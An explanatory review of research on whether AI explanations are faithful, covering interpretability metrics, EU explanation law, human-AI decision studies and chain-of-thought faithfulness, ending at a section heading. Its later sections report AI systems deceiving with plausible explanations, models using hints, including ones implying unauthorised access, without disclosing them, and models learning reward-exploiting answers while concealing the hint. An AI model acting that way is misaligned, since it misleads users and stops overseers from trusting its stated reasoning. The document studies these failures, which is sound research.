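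They also warned against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people do a task. They imagined a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model's answer when the heatmap looked sensible, reject it otherwise, and make better decisions. The heatmaps would be useful even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

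*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, describes the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to be plausible serves to convince them that it is correct.

### "Explanations must be wrong"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects approximating a black box, a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. It defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead, so any explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are.

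A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". The news organisation ProPublica fitted a surrogate to COMPAS, a secret model used in American courts. The surrogate used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too, which Rudin thinks was a mistake. COMPAS may depend on race only through other features correlated with it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

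The argument is strong against surrogates for a whole model, such as TREPAN's trees. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "If your income had not been high, we would have refused you" is true of the lender's program, although nobody could work out the program's other decisions from that sentence alone. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out too much to be useful. In one example, the heatmaps for why a photograph might show a husky and why it might show a flute look almost the same.

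Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read. Rudin reports that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones for structured data with meaningful features. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of those items incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed banning black-box models from high-stakes decisions unless whoever deploys one can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

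This is a good rule for loans and bail, but it offers little help with tasks such as translation, which a model with three rules can't do. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Researchers had made that claim about attention before Jain and Wallace cast doubt on it.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rested on three assumptions that researchers usually left unstated. The lender's program violates all three.

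The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It implies that a surrogate whose outputs differ from the model's is unfaithful, which is the basis for measuring fidelity. It also implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions.

If the lender's program checked the credit record and the guarantor in the reverse order, its trace would change but its decisions would not. The model assumption therefore implies that traces are unfaithful, although each one accurately records what its program did. Programs that reason the same way do make the same decisions, but so can programs that reason differently.

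Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay much the same when a small change to the input leaves the output unchanged. Researchers have tested this by adding a constant to the input and checking whether the explanation changes.

If the approved applicant loses her clean record, only one feature changes and the program still approves her. But it now has to check for a guarantor, so a faithful trace must change. The assumption is also hard to apply to text, because a word cannot change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

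The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they test a heatmap by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. But whether the approved applicant's credit record matters depends on whether she has a guarantor, so the two do not contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption because researchers use it, and say they do not necessarily endorse it.

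Because these assumptions are so fragile, a determined researcher can nearly always find a case where a method looks unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was wasting effort on such counterexamples. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of inputs but not another.

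They left the exact measure for others to develop. Averaging faithfulness over all inputs would not answer Rudin's complaint, because a user would still not know whether the explanation they were given was faithful. Measuring faithfulness for particular groups of inputs, or for single inputs, would be more useful.

### Scoring the two properties separately

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that supported the right answer. It scores a model's rationale for plausibility by comparing it with the human one, and for faithfulness by deleting text and running the model again.

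Suppose a person marks five words in a film review, and the model selects four of them and one other. The two rationales share four words and cover six in total, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. This counts as a match because it exceeds 0.5. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues used AUPRC, which rises towards 1 as the words people marked move to the top of the ranking.

The two scores for faithfulness are

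comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where x is the full text, r is the rationale, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose that probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.55 when the rationale is deleted, and 0.85 when the model receives only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the deleted words mattered. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words alone were almost enough. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency score is better.

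A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review contains "awful", "dull" and "tedious", the word "awful" may be enough for a negative rating, but deleting it may change little because the other two remain. For the lender's program, income alone has the best possible comprehensiveness score, 1, but also the worst sufficiency score, 1, because income was necessary but not enough.

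The rationale "high income and clean record" gets perfect scores of 1 and 0. So does "high income and guarantor", although the program never checked the guarantor. The scores measure which inputs the output depends on, not which steps the program took.

A rationale containing the whole application would also get perfect scores, so comparisons have to control for length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues proposed selecting the top-scoring words, as many as people had marked on average in that dataset. The faithfulness score then depends on human judgement, but only through the rationale's length. For their main results, they instead averaged the faithfulness scores of rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

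| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
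| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | Random scores | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, but its comprehensiveness score was almost three times that of attention. Anyone who measured only agreement with people would have picked the wrong method for debugging. On e-SNLI, however, LIME did better than attention on all three measures. LIME has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it works by deleting words, much as the test does.

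DeYoung and colleagues considered models built like Lei and colleagues', with a selector and a predictor, faithful by construction, so they scored the models' explanations only on agreement with people's. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard that is too generous, since the selector could decide the answer itself and signal it to the predictor through the words it selects.

### The trouble with deleting things

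A text with its most important words missing is often not normal English, and a photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike any the model saw in training. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect could be. Their network was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a fixed colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, it was 63.53% accurate. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

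Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. An attribution method scores every pixel in the training and test pictures.
2. The researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. They train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The more it falls, the better the method's score.

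The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine several noisy gradient maps did much better.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the answer. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell when they did not retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

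But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. Suppose a lender's network uses salary and ignores tax paid, which carries nearly the same information. A faithful explanation would highlight salary. After the researchers delete salary, a new network can learn to use tax instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the features carrying the same information are gone. This can show that features are redundant, but not which of them the original network used.

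Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further flaw by blurring heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add any information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. This is probably because a blurred heatmap removes solid areas of a picture, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can still recognise the object. In a test on photographs of birds, pixels were removed at random, without regard to what the original network used. Retrained networks were 71% accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after losing a random rectangle of the same total area.

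They also proved that a heatmap's ROAR score can improve even as the heatmap loses all its information about the model. In their example, the first of two features determines the right answer and the second is irrelevant. A heatmap that always highlights the first feature gets the best possible score, even for a model that relies on the second.

Retraining therefore makes the shortened texts familiar, but the model tested is no longer the one being explained. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to retrain, which takes much less computation but tests the original model on unfamiliar inputs. Their random scores partly control for this, because deleting the same number of random words also makes a text strange. If deleting the words a method selects causes a much larger drop than random deletion, the method has probably found words that matter, although deleting some words may make a text stranger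 than deleting others.

### Do the two properties conflict?

Researchers often assume that making an explanation more faithful makes it less plausible. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested this on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, identifying the purpose of a user's request, and labelling the topic of news messages. They applied six attribution methods to two types of language model. They measured faithfulness with deletion scores like ERASER's, and plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with one by GPT-4, a larger language model. GPT-4's rankings had correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of a single human researcher.

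Shapley values and LIME were the most faithful of the six methods. On the reviews and requests, over 60% of the four words they ranked highest were also in GPT-4's top four. Lu and Ma concluded that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The reviews and requests averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by roughly half. Over the full rankings, the methods' results correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. On the longer news messages, deleting the words GPT-4 chose reduced the classifiers' confidence more than deleting the words chosen by any gradient or attention method, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers' internals. The classifiers apparently relied on many of the words a reader would expect.

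That suggests the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the model. An explanation can be both faithful and plausible if the model uses the same clues as a sensible person. But if a model labels huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation has to mention the snow, which will seem implausible to someone who expects reasons about the animal. The two properties therefore conflict when a model has gone wrong, which is when a developer most needs a faithful explanation. Averaging over accurate models on easy tasks will mostly hide this conflict.

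*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that language models whose written explanations were more plausible also scored higher on a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal workings. But its authors urge caution because the sample was small, and the correlation could arise because larger models do better on both. The correlation doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations by the same model is more likely to be faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausibility, and that researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness that they could use to correct this.

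In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argued that the existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models because all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail:

- The same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single run proves little.
- Removing a comma can change the answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
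- A model may keep its answer after a researcher deletes the relevant words, because it relies on knowledge from training. Deletion can also make it refuse to answer.

These objections justify changing how researchers run the tests, but not abandoning them. Repeating each run many times would deal with much of the random variation. Researchers could also measure how often irrelevant changes, such as a missing comma, alter the answer, and subtract that from the effect they are testing. The third objection partly supports deletion tests. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the answer stays the same when they are deleted, those words were not necessary. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

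Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better decisions. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Those arguments are justifications, which the doctor can check against the patient's records. The proposal works less well for auditing the model, which Herrewijnen and colleagues also want explanations to support, and they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation.

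### What European law requires

European law now requires some explanations to be both accurate and understandable. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

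The ruling interprets a binding part of the GDPR that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, on the site datenschutz notizen, quotes the ruling as requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so the lender's story about employment history would not qualify, however convincing. A printout of the weights would not qualify either, because it is not concise or intelligible.

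MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025) reports that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. Some attributions could fail this requirement. If a lender's program ignores employment history, SHAP scores that assign importance to it would mislead the applicant about which data the program used.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to know. A court with access to the lender's rule could check an explanation against it directly. If the lender used a neural network, the court would need an expert to test the explanation, and the expert would face the same choice between deletion and retraining.

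Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include some used in employment, education and access to essential services. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, must provide the explanation, but it may have bought the system from another company and know little about how it works.

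Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to an online edition of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, kept that date for every remaining provision it did not postpone, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it moved the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Article 86 therefore already applies if it counts as a separate right that kept its date. If it counts as one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, people cannot use it until December 2027.

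## 2018 to 2026: what explanations do for the people who read them

A faithful and readable explanation, of the kind the EU Court of Justice requires, may not help a customer challenge a bad decision if it makes the decision look sound. Ye and Johnson's study of auditors did not settle whether reasons help people judge advice or only make them accept it. Later experiments included wrong advice, so researchers could measure over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers.

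### A price formula in plain view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, reported four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added up amounts that included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

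People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. On average, both groups would have done better if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. Participants who could see the model's weights could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who could not see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, had the same result.

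Two further experiments may help explain this. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, half of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights made people worse at correcting the model only when there was no warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, although they did not measure what people looked at.

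The weights were a complete and faithful account of a very simple model, so a lack of faithfulness can't explain why they failed to help.

### Can a team beat both its members?

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate when they worked with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. An explanation could improve such a team just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

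They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Some participants saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In most of the review tests, the explanation was a set of words highlighted by LIME. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments using a test-preparation book.

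On the beer reviews, unaided people were 82% accurate. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score they reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. When LIME's highlights were added, they reached 88%. In none of the three tasks were people significantly more accurate with explanations than with just the recommendation and confidence score.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, which may have taught them to be careful.

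Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its doubtful recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

The logic questions provide little evidence about explanations of a model's reasoning, because the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, without describing how the model chose between them. Plausible justifications misled people on this task.

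### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal of the previous study), tested simulatability, or how well people who have read an explanation can predict a system's outputs. They used two kinds of test:

- **New inputs:** students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
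- **Altered inputs:** students saw an input and its output, and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

The model was wrong on half the inputs, so students could not reliably predict its output just by working out the right answer. They also had to make a prediction every time, whereas the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' test of anchors could answer "I don't know".

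The researchers analysed 2,166 predictions from 39 tests, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared LIME, anchors, prototypes (the most similar known examples), a method that showed step by step which edits would reverse the output, and a combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews it added only 1 point. Prototypes added almost 10 points on altered inputs but did not help with new ones. No other improvement was statistically significant. One of the 20 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance, so these two results need replicating. The confidence intervals were wide, so the study may have missed improvements from other methods.

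In one failure, the anchor for the model's positive rating of a film review was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, along with some other changes, and the anchor gave no information about reviews without "bittersweet".

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated but added only 0.3 points to accuracy on the income model. Across the income tests, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.6 and 5.3 points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predicted usefulness, although they could not rule out a modest link.

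### Preferring the less useful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a clearer conflict between preference and performance. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

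In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task in place of the decision the system is meant to support. In another experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
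| **Making the decision** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who used only the proxy task would have chosen similar plates, which people preferred, and expected both designs to lead to the same performance. Asking people for their preference after the real task would have led the researcher to choose the ingredient list, even though it left people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

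They attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, and people found the similar plates easier to understand. When people only have to judge the meal, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up study supports this account. Eleven people made the real decision while describing their thoughts aloud, which forced them to pay attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

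Explanations raised accuracy on the real decision from 68%, with recommendations alone, to 74%. But only 19 people received recommendations without explanations, and someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

### Reasons with no content

If people often skip the content of an explanation, an empty one might work almost as well. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. For a small favour, "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue, worked about as well as a real reason. For a larger favour, it worked no better than no reason.

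Malin Eiband and colleagues applied this idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a nutrition recommender with real explanations, empty explanations or none. People trusted the recommender about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. Each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it doesn't show that content is irrelevant to trust.

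It does point to a control that many other experiments lack, a third group given an empty explanation of similar length. Without that group, comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of having one at all.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

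Explanations made almost no difference to how well teams of people and AI performed. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, teams scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, they scored 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less emphasis on explanations and study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work.

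Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. In a study of bird photographs, for example, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the team 90%.

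These averages are weaker evidence against explanations than a controlled experiment would be, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. The averages also combine good explanations with bad ones, and the researchers say they had too few studies to test whether explanations help only with certain kinds of AI.

In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

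That result is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' findings, because if an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers, right or wrong, will raise their average score. The result is exploratory. The team tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, while people checked only small samples of that work.

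### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, as the researcher did by hand for the logic questions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could strengthen belief in misinformation. Readers can use an explanation to check a claim, but a deceptive system can choose what to include so that the explanation supports the false answer.

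This can happen even when a system isn't deceptive. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. They saw a classifier's label alone, an explanation by a GPT model, a GPT explanation of the classifier's label, or a GPT explanation that also drew on SHAP scores for the words. The raters found all three kinds of GPT explanation more plausible, faithful and trustworthy than the label alone. When the classification was wrong, average trust was still 96–98% of what it was when the classification was right.

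Participants' ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of it. Adding SHAP scores made explanations seem slightly more faithful but did not help people recognise the faithful ones. However, Aziz measured faithfulness by comparing explanations with words that people had marked as reasons for a label, which is how ERASER measures plausibility. The finding about trust in wrong labels does not depend on this measure, but it comes from only eight people.

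### When checking is cheaper than trusting

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it.

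They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was a much easier way to detect a wrong answer than solving a hard maze alone.

This helps to explain the earlier failures. Someone has to read a beer review to check whether the words LIME highlighted represent it fairly, and by then they can judge the review without the AI. The price formula gave people more numbers without showing that the apartment was odd. Seeing similar plates did make some errors obvious, for example when the simulated AI matched churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

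A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can follow a path and see whether it hits a wall. A doctor cannot check a diagnosis that way, and a loan officer may have to wait years to learn whether an applicant repays. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that explanations will help least with such decisions, unless they point to something people can check now, such as a mistake in the applicant's credit record.

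### What readers can reveal about faithfulness

How well people decide with an explanation is poor evidence of whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, an explanation can help people with a task without being faithful. For example, a correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI only guessed where the exit was. A faithful explanation can also do harm, as the price formula did.

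Trust is worse evidence because it depends on an explanation's content, even when that content is false. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid its bias as when a truthful one revealed it.

Tests of prediction come closer. If an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs on new inputs, they have probably learned something true about the model's behaviour. But they may have learned a pattern that is merely correlated with the real cause, just as a surrogate model can match a lender's decisions by using employment history instead of income.

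A failure to predict is even harder to interpret, because a faithful explanation could fail the test by being hard to remember. In Hase and Bansal's test on new inputs, the students could not look back at the 16 explained examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by planting a known fault in a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier to recognize wolves by the snow in the background. They can then give one group an explanation that reveals the fault, another group an equally fluent one that hides it, and a third group none. If people find the fault only with the revealing explanation, its content has helped them. But the researchers can tell which explanation is faithful only because they planted the fault.

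## 2022 to 2026: does a language model's written reasoning show why it answered?

Researchers have also planted known influences to test a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. In 2022, researchers showed that models did better on multi-step problems when a prompt encouraged them to write out the steps. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without such a prompt. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that ended in a correct answer.

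A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. If it writes "5% of £2,000 is £100", it can use the £100 in the next line. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, unlike the explanations in Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain design. But the model can also answer from the question without using the reasoning it wrote.

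A chain of thought is part of a model's output, not a record of the steps the model executed, though it can resemble MYCIN's history tree in prose. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached them. Readers understandably took this text for an explanation, since it comes before the answer, it is in ordinary language, and writing it improves the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, add that words such as "wait" and "aha!" make the model look as if it is reflecting.

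### Early tests: moving the answer and damaging the reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on a new question, but the pattern never appeared in their written reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes this as a gap between a model's written reasoning and the factors that determine its output. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study had likewise not mentioned the influence of position.

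Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether Claude models changed their answers. *CASE* (2026) precisely defines two such tests. The filler test replaces all the reasoning with dots and measures the share of answers that change. The early-answering test splits the reasoning into sentences and asks for an answer after none of them, after the first, after the first two, and so on. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four did not change it.

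The wording of the reasoning might also carry a code that only the model can use, as the rationales in Lei and colleagues' design could have. Paraphrasing addresses this worry because it keeps the meaning but would probably destroy such a code.

Young reports that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks, and Du and colleagues note that larger models in particular showed signs of unfaithful reasoning. But reasoning can be accurate even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For example, a model might do a sum inside the network and also write the same sum down, so the text would describe the calculation accurately even though the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

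### Hints that models used and did not mention

Anthropic adapted Turpin's approach in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added hints to questions for two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in made-up metadata. Some hints were right and others wrong. After checking that a model had used a hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

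On average, Claude mentioned 25% of the hints it had used, and R1 mentioned 39%. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on the more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Chains of thought that left out the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not omitting hints to save space.

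The researchers then trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would reveal more in it. The rate of mentions at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on one set and 20% on the other.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. This argument is a false explanation like the lender's story about employment history, except that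 the model writes it before giving the answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were contrived and used only multiple-choice questions. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, so a model may be less able to leave out its real reasons on harder tasks.

### Twelve more models, and the trouble with counting mentions

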